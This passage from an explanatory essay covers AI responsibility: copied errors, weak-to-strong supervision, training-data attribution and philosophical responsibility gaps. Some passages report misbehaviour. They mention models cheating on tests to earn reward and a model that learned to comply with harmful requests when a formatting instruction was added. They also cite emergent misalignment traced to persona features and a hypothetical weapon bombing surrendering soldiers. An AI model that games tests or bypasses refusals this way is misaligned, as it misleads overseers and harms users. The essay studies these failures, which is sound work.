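Engineers can avoid depending on the demonstrator's habits or opinions if they can measure success directly. A chess program, for example, can learn from which side wins. AlphaZero learned this way by playing against itself, and it far surpassed the earlier champion programs. Likewise, the car's speed sensor shows whether it stopped at a stop sign.

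Engineers can start from a cloned driver and then use reinforcement learning with a penalty each time the car rolls through a stop sign. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the pull towards the cloned behaviour has strength β = 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of rolling fall by a factor of e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. A car that rolled through 300 stop signs in 1,000 before this training would then roll through about 3.

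The check must measure what people care about. A reward for reaching zero speed wouldn't stop the car from halting in the middle of the junction, and programmers who reward passing tests may get a model that passes them by cheating. Some qualities, such as politeness, have no sensor, so the developer has to rely on people's judgement again. DAgger doesn't provide an outside check, because it asks the original demonstrator for more answers.

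### Was it a mistake or what the person wanted?

All these remedies need information or assumptions beyond the demonstrations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their errors. A system therefore cannot work out what a person wanted, and do it without their mistakes, just by observing them for long enough. This limit applies to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour.

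They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and p is a "planner", which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and lapses. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, π, still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Any R will do, because there is always a planner that ignores the goals and produces π regardless. For a driver who rolls through stop signs, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

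| Explanation | What the driver wants | How the driver acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | To obey the law and get home | Reasonably well, with lapses at stop signs |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what the driver does, rolls included | Always picks the best action |
| Without goals | Nothing | By fixed habit |
| Perfectly perverse | To avoid everything the driver does | Always picks the worst action |

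More observation can't show which explanation is right, because the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. But a helpful machine should stop if the driver is careless and roll if the driver is perfectly rational.

The natural response is that the last three explanations are silly and that we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument goes as follows:

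1. Any explanation (p, R) produces the behaviour when a computer runs p on R. A program for the explanation is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, and K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some small c.
2. Each silly explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "want whatever π does". So K(silly) ≤ K(π) + c′.
3. Putting these together, K(silly) ≤ K(p, R) + c + c′. No explanation, however sensible, can be simpler than the silly ones by more than a few lines.

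Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They also admit that complexity depends on the programming language, and that somebody could design a language to make the true explanation short. That person would already have to know the true explanation.

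The result doesn't prevent us from making assumptions. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. They hope a few of these would be enough to infer the rest from data. For instance, if someone types "teh" and immediately changes it to "the", we could assume that the correction is closer to what they wanted. That rules out the perverse typist and the typist who wanted every keystroke.

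The assumption about how people choose has to be a good one. A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is an action's value to the person and β is how reliably they choose better actions. This accounts for occasional slips. But if a driver rolls through 90 of 100 stop signs out of habit, a system using this formula infers that rolling through is worth ln(9)/β more to the driver than stopping, and so treats the habit as a strong preference.

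Rankings supply some of the missing information. Brown and colleagues, who developed D-REX, accept that observation alone cannot identify the reward, but calculate that if each random comparison rules out half of the remaining reward functions, about seven comparisons eliminate 99 percent of them. This assumes that every comparison is correct, and random comparisons of this type aren't available in practice.

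For many harmful errors, the developer doesn't need to solve this problem. For example, the law requires a full stop whatever the driver wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters most for a machine that is supposed to serve someone's wishes and can infer them only from that person's behaviour.

### Weak teachers and strong students

What if the student knows more than the teacher to begin with? OpenAI studied this in 2023, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The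 "performance gap recovered" is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the student gets 75 percent and the copy trained on correct answers gets 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that copy.

A GPT-4 student trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80 percent. On predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10 percent.

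The students also copied errors. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, they share at least 10 mistakes. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued, because it had begun to fit the supervisor's errors.

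How much the student improved on its supervisor depended heavily on the kind of error in its labels. The student did much better than its labels when the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, but only barely better when they made the supervisor's mistakes easy to predict. In an extreme test, they put the supervisor's answer into each question, and the share of the gap recovered dropped to almost nothing. Larger students copied fewer errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this encouraging trend may not last, because future models will have trained on vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

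*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations of why a student improves on its teacher: it can represent more, its training discourages it from fitting every detail, or training stops before it has absorbed the errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in some simple networks the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, they find that the student does not improve on the teacher.

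Results on real models are mixed too. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a strong model learned mathematics from a small specialist model. With an existing method, the strong model's score on hard science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the specialist's 51.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9. The paper suggests that the student absorbed the specialist's limitations, although a drop that small could be chance. A new method raised both scores. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) mentions a simpler remedy for reasoning tasks, which is to train the student only on the weak model's attempts that have passed a check.

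A recent paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compares methods tuned by people with methods found by AI agents. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23 percent of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days looking for better methods and recovered 97 percent. One of these methods compared the weak labels with signals inside the strong model and gave much less weight to labels that conflicted with those signals.

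The agents had an outside check when they reached 97 percent. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct answers, so these scores guided their search for a method even though the student never trained on the answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding. But when the company tried the agents' approach on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no significant improvement.

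### When copying is a choice

A developer cannot always excuse a copied error by saying that the system only learned what people taught it. If the developer knew about the error, or could easily have found it, and had an effective remedy at a reasonable cost, it chose to leave the error in. For example, a self-driving car developer can give rolling stops less weight in training and measure the trained car's speed at stop lines. If the car still rolls through most stop signs when it goes on sale, the developer cannot reasonably blame the drivers in the training clips.

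A developer is sometimes right to keep a copied behaviour, and Tesla may have a point about keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit. But the developer then has to defend the behaviour on its merits, as if an engineer had written it.

The remedy has to suit the error. Hiring ten times as many raters won't stop a chatbot from flattering users if the raters themselves prefer flattery. It would also be unfair to blame a company for not using a technique that has worked only in a laboratory. After the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, nobody could call a developer careless merely for not adopting the agents' method.

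The organisation that runs the training controls these remedies, so it bears most of the responsibility for an avoidable error. Annotators and recorded drivers can't reweight the data or set the temperature.

A developer can become responsible for an error that was nobody's fault at first. Suppose a system learns to read scans from radiologists who all overlook the same rare tumour. If medicine doesn't yet recognise the tumour, no vote or ranking by radiologists will expose the mistake, and the developer may have done everything it reasonably could. Then a hospital publishes biopsy results for several hundred patients, and the developer can compare the system's answers with them in an afternoon. If the developer keeps selling the old version without checking, patients whose tumours the system then misses have good reason to blame it.

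## Can a harmful behaviour be traced to the training that caused it?

Blaming a particular trainer for a copied error requires some evidence that the system would have behaved differently without that trainer's input. The most direct test is to train the system again without that input. If a self-driving car rolls through stop signs, the developer can delete one driver's trips from the training data, retrain the system and see whether the car still does it. Researchers call the search for links between a system's behaviour and its training data training-data attribution.

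Retraining takes a lot of computation, because a developer with a million examples would need a million runs to test each one separately. The results also depend partly on chance. Developers usually choose the starting weights and the order of the examples at random, so two runs on the same data produce different systems. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore keep the weights' starting values and the order fixed and change only the data. This suits questions of blame, since an injured cyclist wants to know about the car in the accident rather than the average car the company might have trained.

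### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the behaviour under investigation, and θ* is the trained weights. L is the loss, so L(θ*, z′) is high if the trained system is unlikely to produce z′. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of how those slopes change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. Multiplying the gradient for z by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far each weight would shift without that example. The raised T means that we multiply these shifts by the matching entries in the gradient for z′ and add up the results.

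With n training examples, I/n estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise if the developer removed z. A large positive score therefore means z made the behaviour more likely.

Suppose a car has a single weight, its speed at stop signs, and learns from nine full stops and one roll at 5 mph. If the loss is half the squared difference in speed, training settles on the average, 0.5 mph, and H is 1. The gradient for the behaviour we're investigating, rolling at 5 mph, is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The recorded roll has the same gradient, so its score is (−4.5)(−4.5) = 20.25. Each full stop scores (−4.5)(0.5) = −2.25. The formula correctly picks out the roll. It predicts that removing the roll from the ten examples would raise the loss on rolling at 5 mph by 20.25/10, or about 2.03, while retraining without it raises that loss by about 2.38.

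For a real system, the developer gets a long list of training examples ranked by score, without names or explanations. The scores are also less dependable, because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. And a Hessian for a billion weights would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so every practical method approximates it or avoids it.

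### How accurate it is, and what it costs

Ilyas and Engstrom calculate the influence of training data on a model's output exactly, by working backwards through the whole training run. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with two billion weights, then fine-tuned it again without a random 1 percent of the data. Their predictions of the retrained model's losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. But investigating a single output takes three to five times as much computation as the training, and the predictions get worse as more data is removed.

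Methods that need fewer computing resources can handle much larger models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients and store them for reuse. Once the gradients were stored, they could investigate 1,000 outputs in 14 minutes on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. When they checked the method on a small model by removing single examples and retraining, its estimates had a correlation of only about 0.40 with the true effects. They have not tried it on the much larger body of text used before fine-tuning.

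Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring training examples contain the relevant grammatical pattern or fact. They removed every sentence with a certain pattern or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and looked at the cases that only the first model had learned. A good method should trace those cases to the removed sentences. In the largest model, up to 86 percent of the top ten examples had the right pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30 percent did for "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the best figure was 35 percent. Many high-scoring sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two places. The researchers warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

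The methods are better at sorting large datasets than at identifying individual examples responsible for a behaviour. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. They also tested whether gradients could link insecure code to the unrelated malicious answers that models give after training on it. Given one insecure and one secure example, their method scored the insecure one higher 86.5 percent of the time for one model and 60.4 percent for another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

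The same is true of annotators' work. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how to find raters who had preferred an answer merely because it was long. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. This is a good way to choose which labels to recheck, but a manager who used it to discipline annotators would be wrong more often than not.

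In the most convincing case of tracing, researchers tested the result by retraining the model. OLMo 2, an open model, had learned to comply with harmful requests it previously refused if they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared the model's internal activity before and after the training stage responsible, then searched for a similar difference in that stage's 378,000 comparisons, each of which marked one answer as better than another. In the closest matches, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the one marked as worse refused. Retraining without the 30,000 closest matches cut the behaviour by 63 percent, and retraining with their labels swapped cut it by 78 percent. The search itself cost about $30 in computing time.

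### The records an investigator needs

Developers with good records can trace a behaviour to its training without the mathematics. In late 2025 ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), usage data showed that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Staff then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy had scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. OpenAI could trace this because it had kept the outputs and still knew which rewards it had used.

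An investigator would ideally have four kinds of record. Dataset documentation shows where each example came from, who selected it and which models learned from it. Annotation records show who made each label and what instructions they had, which an investigator needs to tell whether a wrong label came from carelessness or from following the instructions. Dated versions of the reward code show what training encouraged at the time. Operating logs show the system's inputs, its actions and the version of the weights it was running.

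Coeckelbergh (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that data and software pass through many people and organisations over time, some of which may have an interest in misrepresenting their part. Records made during the work are therefore better evidence than recollections after an accident.

Outsiders can see very little of the evidence needed to trace a behaviour to its training in most commercial models. Goodfire could investigate OLMo 2 because its developers had published the training data and intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI published its conclusions about the goblins, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the reward and the training outputs. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary is too general to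 link a model's answer to a particular training example. Openly shared ratings often include a prompt, two answers and a label, but no information about the annotator. Operating logs can be just as hard to get, as the blacked-out fields in Tesla's crash filing showed. A court may be able to order a company to hand over its records if the company kept them.

### Where the trail ends

Some behaviour doesn't depend on any particular example. If 30,000 of 100,000 recorded stops are rolls, deleting one roll lowers the learned probability of rolling by 0.0007 percentage points. Testing examples one at a time would make every driver look irrelevant, although together they taught the habit. Testing examples in groups helps but can also mislead. If two groups of drivers each provide enough rolls to teach the habit, removing either one leaves the habit in place, so neither group appears responsible.

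Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran into this problem with a small-scale version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning. They studied several of the model's habits, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2 percent of the training examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the 10 percent of examples that looked most responsible didn't reduce the habit. For most habits, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. They suspect that the model had already picked up these habits in earlier training and that fine-tuning merely drew them out.

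Tracing works best when the cause is concentrated in recognisable examples. Filtering could remove the habit of refusing harmful requests. In a test where half the data was risky financial advice, an AI judge that read every example found 97 percent of the risky ones, and removing the examples it flagged reduced misaligned answers from 18.7 percent to zero.

Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the system produces its own examples during training. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught a model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving some of its attempts a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted attempts had reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random attempts had no effect. The boosted attempts therefore contributed to the habit, but attribution methods couldn't reliably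 identify them. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the habit, worked about as well. The logs had also stored only hashes, short codes that identify a text without preserving it, so part of the study had to use newly generated attempts. *RL-IF* (2026) found that removing one attempt often barely changes the final behaviour, and tested groups of 4,096 instead.

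When a model learns from other models, the cause of a harmful behaviour may lie in another company's model. Twenty AI models wrote the answers compared in OLMo 2's training data, and removing the data from four of them reduced the harmful behaviour by 84 percent. Explaining why those four wrote such answers would require their own training data, which may be secret. Reading the data may also fail to reveal the cause, as with the number lists that passed a preference for owls from one model to another.

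Tracing a harmful behaviour is harder when a system keeps learning after release, like Tay or Matthias's lift controller, because its weights keep changing. An investigator needs the weights as they were at the moment of the harm and everything the system had learned from until then. If the developer freezes the weights, it has only one version to preserve.

### Can engineers look inside a network yet?

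Researchers can now find out some of what a network has learned by examining its internal activity, so Matthias's 2004 claim that test cases are the only way is no longer strictly true. Goodfire found a pattern in OLMo 2's internal activity that corresponded to the model's compliance with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. When the researchers added this pattern to the earlier, better-behaved version, that version complied with such requests too.

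*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar result for four open models. Turning a few recognisable "persona features" up or down changed how much the models misbehaved, and the researchers traced those features to web documents about villains and domination. *Watch the Weights* (2025) started from the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights. In one version of OLMo, it found signs of training on prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and a search of the training data confirmed this.

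These methods give only a partial view. *Watch the Weights* found no sign of political content, although such content made up about 2 to 4 percent of the data. The model's behaviour on politics may have hardly changed, or the method may have missed the change. Researchers also check their interpretations by altering a model and observing what it does, so they still rely partly on the kind of test cases Matthias described. Engineers can look for a particular problem inside a network, but they can't list everything it has learned or prove that it has learned nothing dangerous.

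His claim is now a weaker excuse for developers. Even though nobody fully understands a company's model, the company could have looked for a specific problem in it, especially when the search costs $30.

### Finding a cause and finding fault

Someone who writes a story about a villain may contribute to a model's misbehaviour without doing anything wrong, because they could not have foreseen the effect and had no say in how anyone used the story. It is also uncertain whether the story itself contributes. In the persona study, fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did.

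People who supply training data may be unable to predict its effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples that cause the most misalignment differ from model to model. A high influence score for one example is therefore poor evidence that its supplier was more careless than other suppliers. To judge fault, an investigator has to know what the supplier was told to do, what they knew about the intended use, and whether they could have refused.

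People can also use attribution to shift blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer could try five methods and report only the one that traces the behaviour to a contractor's data. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the method in advance and retraining without the suspect data to confirm the result.

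An investigator can sometimes establish fault without tracing the behaviour to its training. The company whose chatbot guessed drug doses was careless not to test it, whichever ratings taught it to guess. Tracing matters more for deciding whether somebody else was also at fault and when the developer learned the cause. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the source of the goblins, so that model had them too. If the habit had been dangerous, releasing GPT-5.5 without an effective fix would have been much harder to excuse than the original mistake.

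## Is anyone to blame when nobody could predict what the system would learn?

A developer may be able to trace a harmful behaviour to its cause after an accident, yet have had no way to predict it. Matthias thinks this will keep happening with learning machines, and that it would then be unjust to blame anyone. He starts from how people assign blame for ordinary products. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. For a complicated machine, the operating manual divides responsibility in the same way. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who relies on it takes over both the control and the blame, but nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules.

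Matthias gives four cases:

- A vehicle on Mars photographs the ground it crosses and records how hard each crossing was, so that it can avoid similar-looking ground later. It falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars.
- The adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.
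- A system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist tells a healthy patient that they have it. The programmer had made false alarms more likely in order to miss fewer cancers.
- An imaginary version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power. It runs into a child and injures them.

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
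2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its manufacturer and operator can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Without that prediction, they don't have enough control.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.
5. Society can't do without such machines, so it will keep facing harms of this kind.

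### Learning before release and after it

The cancer system doesn't really belong with the other three. Matthias doesn't describe it as learning in use, and its false alarms were expected because the programmer chose to have more of them. Matthias says society as a whole has decided to accept a risky technology in this case. If so, the patient is the victim of a known trade-off that somebody can explain and defend.

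Step 2 depends on the machine continuing to learn after release, as the other machines do. That step fits a chatbot with frozen weights less well, so a defender of Matthias would have to rely on other obstacles to prediction, such as weights that people can't read and the huge number of situations a chatbot may meet. An agent that works on a task for hours also gathers information as it goes, so what it does at the end may depend on things its developer never saw. Testing reduces these obstacles.

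Step 3 is doubtful even for machines that learn in use. A robot dog's manufacturer can limit its speed around children without predicting what it will learn. The lift's manufacturer could add a hand-written rule that overrides the learned policy and sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Such limits only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, but running into a child and leaving a passenger stranded aren't obscure ones.

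### What a failure rate can tell a manufacturer

Matthias admits in a footnote that a manufacturer can make statistical predictions. It might know that 97 percent of its lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance. He considers this useless for deciding who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will work.

People can be blamed for taking a risk even if they don't know exactly what will happen. Suppose a company has sold robot dogs to 200,000 homes, and the robots injure one child a year in every 10,000 homes. The company can expect about 20 injuries a year. If a speed limit costing one euro per robot would prevent most of them, a company that leaves it out can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which children would be hurt.

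Testing gives the manufacturer an idea of the rate. If a machine gets through n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly p = 3/n

A car that handles 3,000 stop signs without a failure probably fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000. A fleet of such cars that meets a million stop signs a day could still fail at nearly 1,000 of them.

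Marino and Tamburrini discuss how far such predictions can go, using a theory of learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". In a standard result of the theory, a learner picks one of |H| possible rules, and the rule fits all n of its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million possible rules, about 1,700 examples are enough to be 95 percent sure of an error rate of at most 1 percent.

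Marino and Tamburrini point out that a developer often can't check whether the theory's assumptions hold, including the assumption that the training examples contain no mistakes. If annotators have labelled some tigers as cats, a low error rate only means that the system's labels usually match the annotators' labels. The guarantee also doesn't rule out disastrous errors, even if errors are rare. A household robot that is right 99 percent of the time might spill coffee in the other 1 percent, or fall downstairs onto somebody.

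Statistics are therefore an answer to Matthias when someone has measured the failure in question, or should have. They don't help with a kind of failure that nobody has imagined, because no one has recorded how often it happens. The responsibility gap is much smaller than he described, but some of it may remain.

### The commander of an autonomous weapon

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates.

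Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, and he rejects all three. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, in which case the army accepted the risk. Sparrow also thinks that an autonomous system can by its nature make choices its programmers didn't predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold a commander responsible in the same way for launching a weapon that then chose its own target. He rules out the machine because nobody can punish it.

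Matthias and Sparrow disagree about what to do when no one is to blame. Matthias thinks society can't give up learning machines and must change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons in war at all.

Sparrow's argument requires a weapon so independent that its commander isn't responsible for what it does, but that can't be held responsible itself. He compares it to a child soldier, whom adults can't fully control and who is too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison also works against him, because people do blame adults who give a child a rifle, partly because an armed child is so hard to control.

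Johannes Himmelreich challenges the claim about commanders in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and that they can be responsible for the results of their orders because they are in command. On this view a commander doesn't need to choose each target, just as an officer who sends a platoon to take a bridge doesn't choose where each soldier steps.

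Himmelreich's argument helps with the control condition, but the knowledge condition still has to be settled case by case. The officer could have prevented a crash caused by a hidden crack in the wing by keeping the aircraft on the ground, yet nobody would blame the officer for the crash. Whether the bombing is different depends on what the officer knew. If the weapon had never been trained to recognise a surrender, or had misread white flags in trials, the officer should have kept it away from soldiers who might surrender. If it had handled thousands of realistic surrenders correctly, the officer has a much better excuse.

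### Blame for an earlier decision

Drunk drivers may be unable to steer by the time they crash, but people still blame them because they could have decided not to drink or not to drive. The same reasoning applies to learning machines. The manufacturer had control when it decided to sell a lift that experiments on its passengers, and the army had control when it bought the weapon.

Matthias partly accepts this. He writes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly warning about its dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Yet this is arguably the main point, because the executive's complaint depends on whether the manufacturer should have sold a lift that could strand people for half an hour, not on why it went to the wrong floor that morning.

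Someone is to blame for a harm their earlier decision led to only if the harm was foreseeable when they made it, and whether it was foreseeable depends largely on how we describe it. If a robot learns that galloping saves power and hits a child in the hall, the useful description is that a heavy robot that can change how it moves may knock over a child. A competent designer would think of that, even without thinking of galloping. A description as broad as "something may go wrong" would make every developer guilty, because it is true of every machine, while one that included the galloping, the hall and the day it happened would be so specific that it excused everyone.

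A foreseeable harm isn't always somebody's fault. A patient can die of a known complication even when the surgeon performs a necessary operation well. If Matthias is right that the building needed a lift and no safer one was available, the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong by selling it. The executive was unlucky, and it's hard to see why that should be a problem for anyone's moral framework. A real responsibility gap requires a harm that nobody could have foreseen but that still seems to call for blame.

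### Would a gap matter?

Marino and Tamburrini, who compared learning robots with children and pets, think Matthias wrongly applies the control requirement for moral responsibility to every kind of responsibility. Where nobody is to blame, society can still decide in advance which damage it will tolerate and who should pay. They want scientists and engineers to help by assessing the risks, together with wider groups of affected people.

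Compensation solves the executive's problem, which was about money, but the parents of an injured child may also want someone to admit having done wrong. A payment alone doesn't acknowledge any wrong that was done. If nobody did wrong, the parents' anger is understandable but nobody deserves it, and a false confession from the manufacturer wouldn't help them.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts. People can ask for explanations, judge someone's character or demand that someone make amends. After an accident with a machine, one of these responses may make sense even if another doesn't. The argument is a useful reminder that blame is only one possible response, but it risks closing the gap merely by broadening the meaning of "responsibility". A manufacturer can behave well by explaining an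 unforeseeable accident and repairing the robot without being to blame for the accident.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps haven't made clear when the gaps occur or why they would be bad. He considers two worries, one about harmful consequences and one about Sparrow's rule for just wars, and finds neither convincing.

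Königs seems right about consequences where companies expect lawsuits, fines and lost customers, because these give them reasons to be careful even if no one can blame them. Where these pressures are weak, a company might benefit from knowing as little as possible about its product. The knowledge condition offers some protection, since a company doesn't escape blame by avoiding tests, but only if outsiders can find out what it could have tested.

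Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also reject the responsibility gap, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They think harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They worry instead about a control gap, which exists when a machine has less control than it should and so poses more risk than is morally acceptable. If robot dogs would injure 20 children a year and society could reasonably accept two, the control gap exists before any child is hurt. Engineers can start closing it before the question of blame is settled.

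Choosing the acceptable level of risk is difficult. Manufacturers tend to favour a higher figure than parents do, and a low average can hide a high risk to one group, such as toddlers. Still, people can argue about a number openly, and a regulator can check whether a product meets it.

John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) discusses decisions in which every option means doing something terrible. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who chooses between them may carry the guilt for years, even if the choice was reasonable. Danaher thinks one advantage of autonomous machines is that people could hand some of these choices over to them, with less harm to themselves.

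That might well be kinder to the doctor. But if the machine learned from doctors' past choices, it will copy them, including any tendency to favour patients like themselves. Delegating the decision would then only make the old choices harder to see. A hospital that finds it painless to delegate may also stop asking whether it could buy a second ventilator. Danaher's argument works best when people have openly agreed on the principle the machine applies, in which case they remain responsible for it.

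### Four gaps and two conditions for control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think both sides have treated several problems as one. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates them:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who meets the conditions for blame | A robot injures a child in a way no one could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to those affected | A doctor follows a system's advice and can't tell the patient why |
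| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A council refuses a benefit because of a score that none of its staff understand |
| Active responsibility | People who know what they must prevent and are able and willing to do it | A hospital and a manufacturer each assume that the other checks for errors |

Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about culpability. The other gaps can exist even when many people are to blame, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that these gaps don't require a learning machine. The hand-written admissions program at St George's is an example, since many of the school's staff couldn't have explained a rejection.

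Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing machines, and the organisations around them, for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing means that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

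Under this definition, a person pressing buttons may not have meaningful control. Suppose an operator has two seconds to approve each target a weapon selects, and approves all of them. The operator can't judge in that time whether the weapon is responding to the right facts. An automatic lift door is under meaningful control without an operator, because it reopens when it touches a hand, as its designers and passengers want, and an engineer understands it and answers for its safety.

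The definition is more useful for designing a system than for deciding who is at fault. A company can satisfy the tracing condition by naming a responsible manager, but this is unfair if the manager lacks the knowledge or authority to prevent harm, because the company has then only chosen in advance whom to blame.

### Copied errors and new behaviour

Copied mistakes should rarely leave a culpability gap, because the mistake is there before anyone releases the system. Suppose a fraction f of the driving clips in a training set shows a certain bad habit. A reviewer who watches m clips chosen at random will see no example of it with probability

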